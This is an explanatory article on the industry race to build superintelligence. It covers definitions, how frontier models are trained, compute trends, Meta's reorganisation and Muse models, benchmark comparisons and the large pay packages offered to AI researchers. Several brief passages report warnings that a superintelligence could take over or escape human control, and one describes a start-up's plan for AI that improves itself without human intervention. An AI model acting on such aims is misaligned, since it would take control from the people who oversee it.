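# The competition to build superintelligence: Meta, Safe Superintelligence and other labs, and the doubts about near-term delivery

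## What is superintelligence, and how did it become a goal that companies announce?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea is decades old, but for most of that time it interested mainly philosophers and a small group of researchers who worried about it. Since 2024 a growing number of companies have said they are building it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has reorganised its AI research around it, Microsoft has a team with "superintelligence" in its name, and start-ups with no products have raised hundreds of millions of dollars by promising to build it. As of December 2026 no company has shown a system that meets the definition.

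Definitions of superintelligence usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a mind that far outperforms people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required a superintelligence to outperform the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

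A system must outperform people at many kinds of tasks to count as superintelligent. Computers have beaten every human at chess for years without anyone thinking them superintelligent. Morris and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind sort systems in a grid by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, the top row is for systems that outperform 100% of humans. The chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure system AlphaFold are in that row, under narrow tasks. Superintelligence is in the same row, under general tasks, and is marked "not yet achieved".

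Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually considered a step below superintelligence. It means AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree about which people and which tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as the standard. They split human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and scored models on each, using tests adapted from human psychological tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4 two years earlier. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories.

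OpenAI has defined AGI in more commercial terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects such definitions, also cites press reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Outperforming people at most jobs is already close to what others would call superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, separates the two ideas more widely, defining a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

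Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, gives reasons in *The Problem* (2024). It points out that when people automate a task, the machine seldom stops at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which much intellectual work lacks. Genewein and colleagues think progress may well continue past the human level, but they also list frictions that could slow or halt it and treat the size of those frictions as an open research question.

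### How far companies stretch the word

OpenAI has used the term "superintelligence" in one of its more demanding senses. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's founders described systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

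Microsoft is deliberately pursuing a narrower kind of superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, starts with the usual distinction that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. He then says that Microsoft instead wants systems that stay within limits, have restricted autonomy and "tend towards the domain specific". His main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that by his account solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest cases, where doctors solve about 20% at best. In the DeepMind grid, such a system belongs in the narrow column with the chess program.

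Meta's "personal superintelligence" is at the weak end of the range. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described a helper that knows its user deeply and understands the user's goals. A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he promised "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years. His examples included an agent that monitors his sleep and one that plans weekend baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. The same essay also foresees AI that works for weeks or months on scientific hypotheses, so Meta uses the word in both its weak and strong senses.

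The loose definition of superintelligence affects what would count as delivering it. If a very good assistant qualifies, Meta could announce superintelligence based on a popular product, and if a specialist system is enough, Microsoft could do so when a diagnostic system reliably beats doctors. Either might be a fine achievement, but neither would show that AI had overtaken people at nearly all intellectual work, which is what people have in mind when they express the largest hopes and worst fears about superintelligence.

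There is no agreed test for superintelligence in the strict sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same complaint about AGI, arguing that a definition barely counts as one if nobody can measure it. The problem is worse for superintelligence, because examiners would have to write and grade questions that the best humans cannot answer. In practice, outsiders have to judge a system by its results in each field.

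### How a frontier model is made

The systems that companies hope to turn into superintelligence are mostly developed from the models behind today's chatbots. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, begins as a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data and has it predict what comes next, one fragment at a time. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and much of how people reason in writing, because all of these improve its predictions.

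A network trained only in this way is good at continuing text but less good at completing tasks, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as with mathematical problems or code that must pass tests.

Developers can also get better answers after training by using more computation on each question. The model writes out long working before replying, or makes many attempts and picks among them. Companies market this as "reasoning" or "thinking". The working can then be used to train the next model, and Genewein and colleagues think this loop is plausibly already running.

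All of this takes computing power, or compute, on a scale that few organisations can afford. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, or roughly a millionfold in total. Each year, chips delivered about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and companies spent about 2.5 times as much on them. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Multiplying the three rates gives 11.25, which the team rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", though it warns that every factor is uncertain. The estimate does not cover how much ability each increase adds, and a good part of the sceptics' case depends on that question.

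Genewein and colleagues write that a shortage of good training data could also block progress, but that developers may get round it by having models generate their own data through trial and error in simulations and the real world. Some investors are instead backing attempts to train AI with less data and less compute. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that a lab founded in late 2025 had raised $1 billion to do this.

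Most gains in algorithms have come from many small changes that add up, with only an occasional breakthrough such as the transformer, the network design that modern language models use. Much of that knowledge is craft, held mostly by people who have already worked on very large training runs, and investors pay high prices for companies that employ them. Recursive Superintelligence, a London start-up with fewer than 30 staff, raised more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). That valuation comes to over $150 million per employee.

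The venture capital firm Leonis Capital has studied young, heavily funded research labs whose founders often come from larger companies. Its report, which appeared in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026), found that pricing such a lab often resembles an auction of the researchers who have left big companies. Because the lab has no revenue, investors look at who founded it and who is willing to join. Such a lab has a strong reason to announce the largest goal it can defend, since the goal is much of what it can offer recruits and backers.

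### From a warning to a company goal

DeepMind was the first company whose main mission was to build AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence (Fortune, 2026). For years, though, companies mostly spoke of AGI, and the word "superintelligence" appeared mainly in warnings. Bostrom argued in his book that such a system would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. OpenAI also gave a warning in a 2023 text, which proposed an international inspectorate modeled on the IAEA, the nuclear agency, and suggested an agreed limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. Within about two years, companies were using the word to name a product goal.

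- May 2023: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever publish OpenAI's proposals on governing superintelligence. In the same month Brockman tells a conference that it is time to think about the step beyond general intelligence, as Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023) records.
- June 2024: Sutskever, who had left OpenAI the month before, founds a company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, covered the launch. The company, Safe Superintelligence, promises "one goal and one product".
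- June 2025: Meta reorganises its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- November 2025: Microsoft announces its MAI Superintelligence Team. Its contract with OpenAI had until then barred it from pursuing AGI on its own, Fortune (2025) reported.
- April 2026: Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, announces $1.1 billion in first-round funding and a mission to "make first contact with superintelligence". The wording comes from Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from its law firm.
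- May 2026: Recursive Superintelligence goes public with its plan for AI systems that improve themselves without human intervention.

By September 2026, Leonis Capital had counted 119 start-up labs, most of them without revenue, that had raised a combined $94.3 billion since 2024. These figures overstate the field described here because they include companies working on robotics and on AI for particular sciences, many of which do not claim to be building superintelligence.

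Genewein and colleagues list some of what frontier systems could do by the end of 2026, at great expense. OpenAI's system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under an outside force. The company's AI had also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. Elsewhere, AI had helped to translate Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. In mathematics and programming, AI was producing work worthy of the best human specialists. Bostrom's definition requires that and more in virtually every field. In August 2026 Zuckerberg, as optimistic as anyone in the industry, still expected superintelligence to be a few years away.

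Which company is ahead is a separate question from whether any of them can reach superintelligence soon. Companies can be compared by their models' scores on the same tests, their computing power and how well they keep their researchers. The distance to superintelligence depends on whether present methods will keep improving, so a company could be well ahead of its rivals and still be nowhere near the goal. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that Silver wants to reach superhuman intelligence without large language models. His company could trail on every current test and still prove to have picked the right method.

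## What has Meta built since it reorganised around superintelligence?

Meta reorganised its AI work because its last family of models, Llama 4, had disappointed. Critics widely considered it a dud after its release in April 2025, as Kahn recounts in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta later admitted that it had obtained some of its published test scores with unreleased versions of the model tuned for particular tasks. The version that ordinary users received did less well. Readers have since had good reason to check Meta's own scores against outside tests.

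Zuckerberg started asking for advice that same month. One of the people he contacted was Alexandr Wang, co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the account he and Wang gave on a podcast in October 2026. The call lasted about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first principle was "talent density", the idea that a small team of exceptional people gets further than a large one. His second was to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg disliked the direction Llama was taking and was ready to rebuild the team, but he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. The two men told this story the week Meta launched its most ambitious model, so it is probably a flattering version.

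### The Scale AI deal and the new laboratory

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the whole company at about $29 billion, and Wang joined Meta as its first chief AI officer. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so they don't give it control. The deal looks like an acquihire, in which a company buys a stake in another firm mainly to obtain its people. Wang and Zuckerberg then tried to recruit researchers from rival laboratories, with pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

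Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took in Meta's existing AI teams as well as the new recruits. In August 2025 he divided it into four groups:

- TBD Lab, which Wang led himself, to train the largest models;
- FAIR, Meta's long-established research laboratory, under Rob Fergus;
- a products and applied research group under Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub;
- an infrastructure group under Aparna Ramani.

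Shengjia Zhao, a recruit from OpenAI, became the laboratory's chief scientist. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the unit but spared TBD Lab, and soon after, Yann LeCun, the founder of FAIR, left to start his own company. The cuts fitted Wang's preference for small teams, but money was also a motive. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* describes further layoffs before the spring of 2026 as a way to offset Meta's spending.

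In March 2026 Meta set up another AI organisation, an applied engineering group outside Wang's control. Maher Saba, who had worked on the company's virtual-reality products, leads the group and reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. An internal memo described its job as building "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". According to Kahn, many observers saw the move as a hedge that would keep AI product development going while Wang's researchers pursued superintelligence.

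### Muse Spark

The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model. Meta called it "small and fast by design" and presented it as a trial of a new training method before spending more on larger models.

Meta's boldest claim, made in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), was that its rebuilt pretraining method could reach a given level of ability with less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick had needed. Its researchers estimated this by training a series of small models, fitting a curve relating performance to compute, and comparing how much compute each method required for the same result. The saving is large, but Llama 4 was a weak starting point. Meta also said that Muse Spark was far more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish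 the base models behind their main products, so the comparison probably leaves out the most important rivals.

Meta also reported steady returns from reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps brought roughly the same gain. This trend makes the results of larger runs easier to predict, but it also means that each further gain of the same size requires twice as much training as the one before. Accuracy also improved on tasks that Meta had held back from training.

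Meta planned to offer Muse Spark to billions of people, so it had to keep the cost of each answer low. During training, it penalised the model for long reasoning. On some tests, including one of competition mathematics, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with much shorter reasoning, and finally lengthened its reasoning again to solve harder ones. A separate "Contemplating" mode runs several agents on a problem in parallel. In this mode, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

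Even by Meta's own figures, Muse Spark was competitive but not the best. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 89.5%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% and the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of that month scored just under 93%. It did better on health questions, beating all three rivals with 42.8% on HealthBench Hard. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the health training data. Meta acknowledged that the model was still behind in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

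This time, outside testing supported Meta's account of its own model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into a single index, gave Muse Spark a score of 52 and ranked it fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, a blog post by the vendor FlowVideo.

### From assistant to agent

Meta spent the summer working on the weaknesses it had admitted. Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July, mainly improved the model's agentic work, in which it pursues a task over many steps and uses other software. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes a model that can break up a project, hand the parts to other agents and take back any that they cannot finish. When it operates a computer, it can write a short program to do a repetitive job instead of clicking through every step. It can process a million tokens, or fragments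 of text, at once.

Meta also opened its models to outside developers with version 1.1, in a public preview. Zuckerberg presented the low price as an attack on other laboratories, whose pricing, he said, "is very extreme and has very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta can subsidise its models from advertising, which companies that depend on subscriptions and developer fees cannot do. It also names a comparably intelligent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that cost less to run. Meta's low prices therefore reflect its willingness to spend money on winning customers, and only partly the efficiency of its models.

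Meta made more ambitious claims for the July model than for its predecessor, saying it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and beat Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). Artificial Analysis scored the model at 53.2. Version 1.2 followed on 5 August and reached about 56.8, according to the software consultancy Tenten. Most of that improvement was in agentic work, where Artificial Analysis's separate index rose by about 9.6 points, while its coding index rose by less than one.

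Meta made these abilities available to the public when it launched the Muse app in the United States on 8 September. The app works across a person's other apps, draws on personal information and continues tasks in the background (Keverenge, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, 2026). It soon became the most popular free app in Apple's store. Witman cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, and Zuckerberg has since said that over 10 million people have used it. The launch gave Meta a popular product of the kind Zuckerberg had promised, but download figures are weak evidence of how capable the underlying model is.

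### Muse Wonder and the claim to be at the frontier

On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the laboratory's models that it calls frontier-class, along with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) called the pair an important test of the company's investment. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

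Meta mainly advertises two abilities. Active Memory carries important facts about a user between conversations and brings them up when relevant. Active Focus keeps the model working on a difficult goal, trying other approaches when it gets stuck and checking with the user before important actions. Both would make an assistant much more useful. But Active Memory, as Meta describes it, retrieves details about the user, which is a smaller achievement than continual learning, where a system acquires lasting new skills from experience.

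Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also reports an experiment on generalisation, meaning how well a model handles situations unlike those it was trained on. Meta's researchers compared Muse Wonder Full with its smaller relative, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks representing the work Meta had concentrated on late in training and on tasks it had not targeted. They varied how much computation the models could use to answer. More computation helped both models on the untargeted tasks by similar amounts. But Muse Wonder Full did better on those tasks than the Muse Spark trend would have predicted from its score on the targeted ones.

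Meta says this is because Muse Wonder Full started from a larger and stronger pretrained model, and later training generalises better from such a base. This is the most interesting technical claim Meta has made since the reorganisation, because it suggests that scaling makes models more broadly capable as well as raising their scores on tests that developers have practised for. But the evidence is thin, because it compares two models that differ in more than size, on tasks that Meta chose.

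Based on its own comparisons, Meta says that the new models achieve state-of-the-art results in personal and professional agents, memory and coding. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, developers can use Muse Wonder through the company's regular API, but only subscribers to its coding tool, Muse Code, can use Muse Wonder Full. This restriction makes it harder for outsiders to compare the stronger model with its rivals.

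### A cheaper model in November and December

Independent evidence is better for Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, released on 9 November. Meta designed it for tasks that agents repeat often, such as extracting information from documents or completing small pieces of code. It was the first model that Meta trained with the help of Muse Wonder Full, and it costs 10 cents per million input tokens. TrustList's *Muse Ember* reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 36 points, compared with a median of 24 for similar models. That score uses a later version of the index, so it can't be compared with Muse Spark's 52 in April.

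An update on 8 December raised the score to about 41. The table shows the Artificial Analysis results reproduced in Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026), with each model at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Muse Ember 1.1 | 40.8 | $0.077 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | 36.1 | $0.136 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.5 | $0.411 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.9 | $0.152 |

Meta leads this class on both quality and price, but its coding results remain uneven even here. On FrontierCode, which judges whether a model's work is good enough to merge into a real software project, Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scored 29.7, behind Claude Haiku 5.5 at 34.9. Comparing cheap models also doesn't show which lab is closest to superintelligence, since rivals keep their best methods for much larger models.

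One of Meta's tests for Muse Ember is the "Personal Superintelligence Index", which Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes as an internal composite of personal and knowledge work. Muse Ember 1.1 scored 50.6 on it. Meta uses "superintelligence" here in its weaker sense, so the score does not mean that the model is halfway to superintelligence.

### What Zuckerberg means by personal superintelligence

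In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", that the improvement was slow but undeniable, and that superintelligence was "now in sight", VentureBeat reported. The letter contained no measurements. Since then Meta has said that its researchers use Muse Spark 1.1 to automate some work on developing and evaluating models, and Muse Wonder Full helped to train Muse Ember. Both are real uses of AI in AI research, but neither is a system that improves itself without people directing the work.

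In the rest of the letter, Zuckerberg said he wanted AI to help individuals pursue their own aims, and warned that it could otherwise become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He expanded on this in his August 2026 essay, arguing that prosperity comes from individual empowerment and that the main purpose of superintelligence is invention. He predicted that people with powerful tools would start more businesses and that employment would rise over time. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through an auction, with prices that moved with demand.

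The essay's argument about safety starts with the balance of power. Zuckerberg reasoned that if a few companies, governments or the AI itself controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* quotes his conclusion that "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He added that most other laboratories build AI for institutions, so their success would strengthen institutions at the expense of individuals. The argument has some force because people disagree about what makes a good life, and even a well-meaning single authority could easily impose its own answer.

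Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole plan. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was ultimately one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. He worries that spreading such systems widely does not help if nobody can control them.

If concentrated control is the danger, as Zuckerberg argues, giving billions of people a powerful personal agent that runs in Meta's data centres removes only part of it. Meta still decides what the agent can do, what it costs and whether it stays available, and Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes in Meta. People would be more independent if they could run the models themselves.

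### Open weights, closed models and a partial return

Meta released the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers a network learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers could run and modify them. Companies often call this open source, although they usually withhold the training data and other components. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A year later, he wrote in his letter on personal superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

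Meta then released Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, called this a pivot away from the company's open-weights strategy. At first Meta was even more restrictive than its rivals, because it let only selected partners build on the model. The company hoped to open later versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the Muse family would include open models.

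Meta partly kept that promise on 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, by releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change it freely, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta trained it on the outputs of a larger Muse model, a method called distillation. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that it can run on a single graphics processor, so people can keep private documents on their own machines.

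The essay also discussed distillation. American officials want to stop Chinese companies from using it to copy American models, but Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", Chan (2026) wrote in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Meta has an obvious interest in that principle because it is trying to catch up.

Muse Glimmer was useful but did not lead its field. In Meta's own tests it mostly beat Qwen3.6, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Artificial Analysis ranked it slightly behind, as Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, but it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Ember only as services that run on its own or its partners' computers. Meta has thus opened a model small enough for a personal computer and kept its most capable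 ones closed, which only partly addresses Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power.

### The cost, and what Meta has to show for it

Data centres and chips cost Meta far more than the Scale AI deal. Its capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, was $72.2 billion in 2025. As of October 2026, the company expected to spend roughly double that in 2026, between $130 billion and $145 billion. Some of this spending also supports Meta's social networks and advertising, so the total overstates what Meta spends on pursuing superintelligence.

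Meta's leaders knew how much depended on the new models. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the finance chief, took him aside several times at a meeting in Hawaii at the end of 2025 to warn him that if the next model failed, the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg remembered asking Wang whether he was sure that it would work before the company spent $100 billion or $200 billion. The figures were offhand, but they are close to what Meta is now spending.

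Witman writes that each increase in the budget has unsettled investors. They have already seen Zuckerberg spend tens of billions of dollars of Meta's money on a virtual world that few people wanted to use. Google and Microsoft can rent out spare computing power through their large cloud businesses, while Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising. That income gives Meta more time than a start-up would have, and unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote Zuckerberg.

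With this money, Meta has recovered much of what it lost with Llama 4. Within a year of the reorganisation it had a respectable model again, and by December it had released several more, along with a popular app and one of the best low-priced models available. The decision to start from scratch has therefore worked technically. It is harder to say how much credit Wang's small teams deserve, because Meta changed its training methods, staff and computing budget at the same time.

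Meta has not shown that it leads the other frontier labs, and the returns on its spending are still uncertain. Its progress towards superintelligence in the strict sense is even harder to see. Meta demonstrated Muse Wonder in October by having it plan a wedding seating chart, deal with an insurance claim and build a kitchen game. A month earlier, OpenAI's system had settled a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

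## How much were AI researchers offered, and what did the money buy?

Meta built its new laboratory largely by hiring from its competitors. The pay it offered in the summer of 2025 was widely reported, but most of the figures come from unnamed sources, and Meta disputes several.

AI researchers were already well paid. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) put base salaries for Meta's research engineers at up to $440,000, with shares and bonuses that could double or triple the total. According to *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (Ng, 2025), many people who trained large models earned $5 million to $10 million a year even before Meta's offers. For comparison, the median pay of S&P chief executives in 2024 was $17.1 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

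### The $100 million signing bonus

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, started the dispute on 17 June 2025, when he said on his brother Jack's podcast, *Uncapped*, that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". He said the offers included signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in pay each year, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Meta did not immediately respond when CNN (2025) asked for comment.

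Altman could have heard about the offers from employees who received them, but he also had an interest in quoting a large number. A large number made the people who stayed at OpenAI look loyal, and it could lead Meta's next candidates to ask for more. The Decoder (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether he had heard the figure inside OpenAI or was trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting.

Later that month Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that the figure applied to them. ICT Frame's *Meta’s Multi-Million Dollar AI Offers* quotes him as writing, "No, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news." This is good evidence about his own case, since he knew his contract. But he did not say what the three would earn in total, and Altman had not named them.

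At a staff meeting that leaked to The Verge, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman dishonest for implying that Meta made such offers to everyone. "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot," he said, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*. Bosworth did not deny the size of the largest offers, but he said that a few leadership roles commanded a premium and that the terms were "all these different things", not a sign-on bonus. TechCrunch's *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* found a four-year package of about $100 million believable for a very senior leader, because most of Meta's named officers already earned between $20 million and $24 million a year.

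At the start of July, Wired reported even larger packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, citing several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Meta had reportedly made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said such statements were false and that others had misrepresented the company's packages "all over the place". DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that none of the ten OpenAI researchers who had joined Meta by then had received an offer of $300 million. If both reports are right, the people who got the largest offers turned them down.

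Bosworth, a Meta executive, has thus confirmed that the company paid a few senior recruits unusually well. According to Wired, he also told staff that Meta had offered some of these recruits $100 million in total compensation (salary, bonuses and shares). *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* ("The buyer's books set the price of AI talent"; 宁, 2026) reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value that companies create. Reports of first-year pay above $100 million rely on unnamed sources. Meta has not confirmed Altman's literal claim of a $100 million signing bonus, and no one has confirmed receiving one.

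### The best-documented offers

Reporters have put figures on a few individual offers. Ruoming Pang ran the Apple team that built its foundation models, the large models behind its AI features. When he left for Meta in July 2025, Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), first cited sources who put his pay at tens of millions of dollars a year. Within days, Bloomberg reported a total of more than $200 million over several years. Apple did not try to match the offer.

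According to some coverage, Pang's package exceeded the pay of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* gives Cook's pay as $74.6 million for one year. Spread over four years, $200 million would be $50 million a year, so the claim holds only if it compares several years of Pang's pay with one year of Cook's.

Matt Deitke was 24 and had dropped out of the University of Washington. At the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, he had worked on Molmo, a chatbot that handles images and sound as well as text. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times report that Meta would pay him $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. The deal is structured like those Wired described, which makes the reports of very large first-year payments more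 credible.

The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before moving to OpenAI. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. After Murati refused to sell the company, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its staff. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that Tulloch's package could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. Stone called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later, in October 2025, on terms that neither side has disclosed.

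### How a package works

Packages at Meta's laboratory included a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares. The shares were the largest part, according to the Bloomberg report that 9to5Mac quotes. Employees receive the shares gradually, as they vest, and usually lose any unvested shares when they leave. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* says that Meta typically tied its grants to performance, and could also spread them over more than the usual four years or vary the payout with its share price. However, Wired reported that some grants vested at once. Meta probably negotiated different terms with different people.

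Contracts that a newspaper could describe as $200 million deals can pay very different amounts to a researcher who leaves early. Suppose a researcher accepts $200 million over four years, made up of a $20 million signing bonus, a salary of $1 million a year and $176 million in shares, and leaves after seven months. If the shares vest every quarter, the researcher has received two of the sixteen instalments, worth $22 million, and leaves with about $43 million in total. If they vest once a year, the researcher has no shares and keeps about $21 million. If the contract also requires anyone who leaves within a year to repay the bonus, a common condition, the researcher keeps only about $600,000 in salary.

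Part of a large signing bonus may also replace money that the recruit gives up. Someone who leaves a start-up often forfeits unvested shares, and Bloomberg's sources said Meta raised the bonus in such cases. Meta pays the full bonus, but the recruit gains only the amount that exceeds the value of the lost shares.

Companies can also recruit people by buying a stake in their business, as Meta did with Scale AI. It made a smaller deal of this kind for Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who was then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Before hiring them, Zuckerberg agreed to acquire NFDG, the venture capital firm they had founded, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. NFDG had backed Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and the chatbot maker Character.ai. A purchase like this pays founders for something they already own, so the money does not show up in their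 pay. If Meta also took over the firm's investments, it gained an indirect stake in the company Gross was leaving.

However, buying a company does not guarantee that its people will stay long. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and part of his team from Character.ai. In June 2026 he announced he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

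### Why an employer might pay so much

Even the largest of these packages is small compared with the cost of data centres and chips. Wired reported a top figure of $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. If Meta gave 50 people that much, the total would be $3.75 billion a year, under 3% of the $130 billion to $145 billion it expected to spend on capital in 2026. If one of them made $137 billion of that spending 0.055% more productive, the gain would cover that person's pay for the year.

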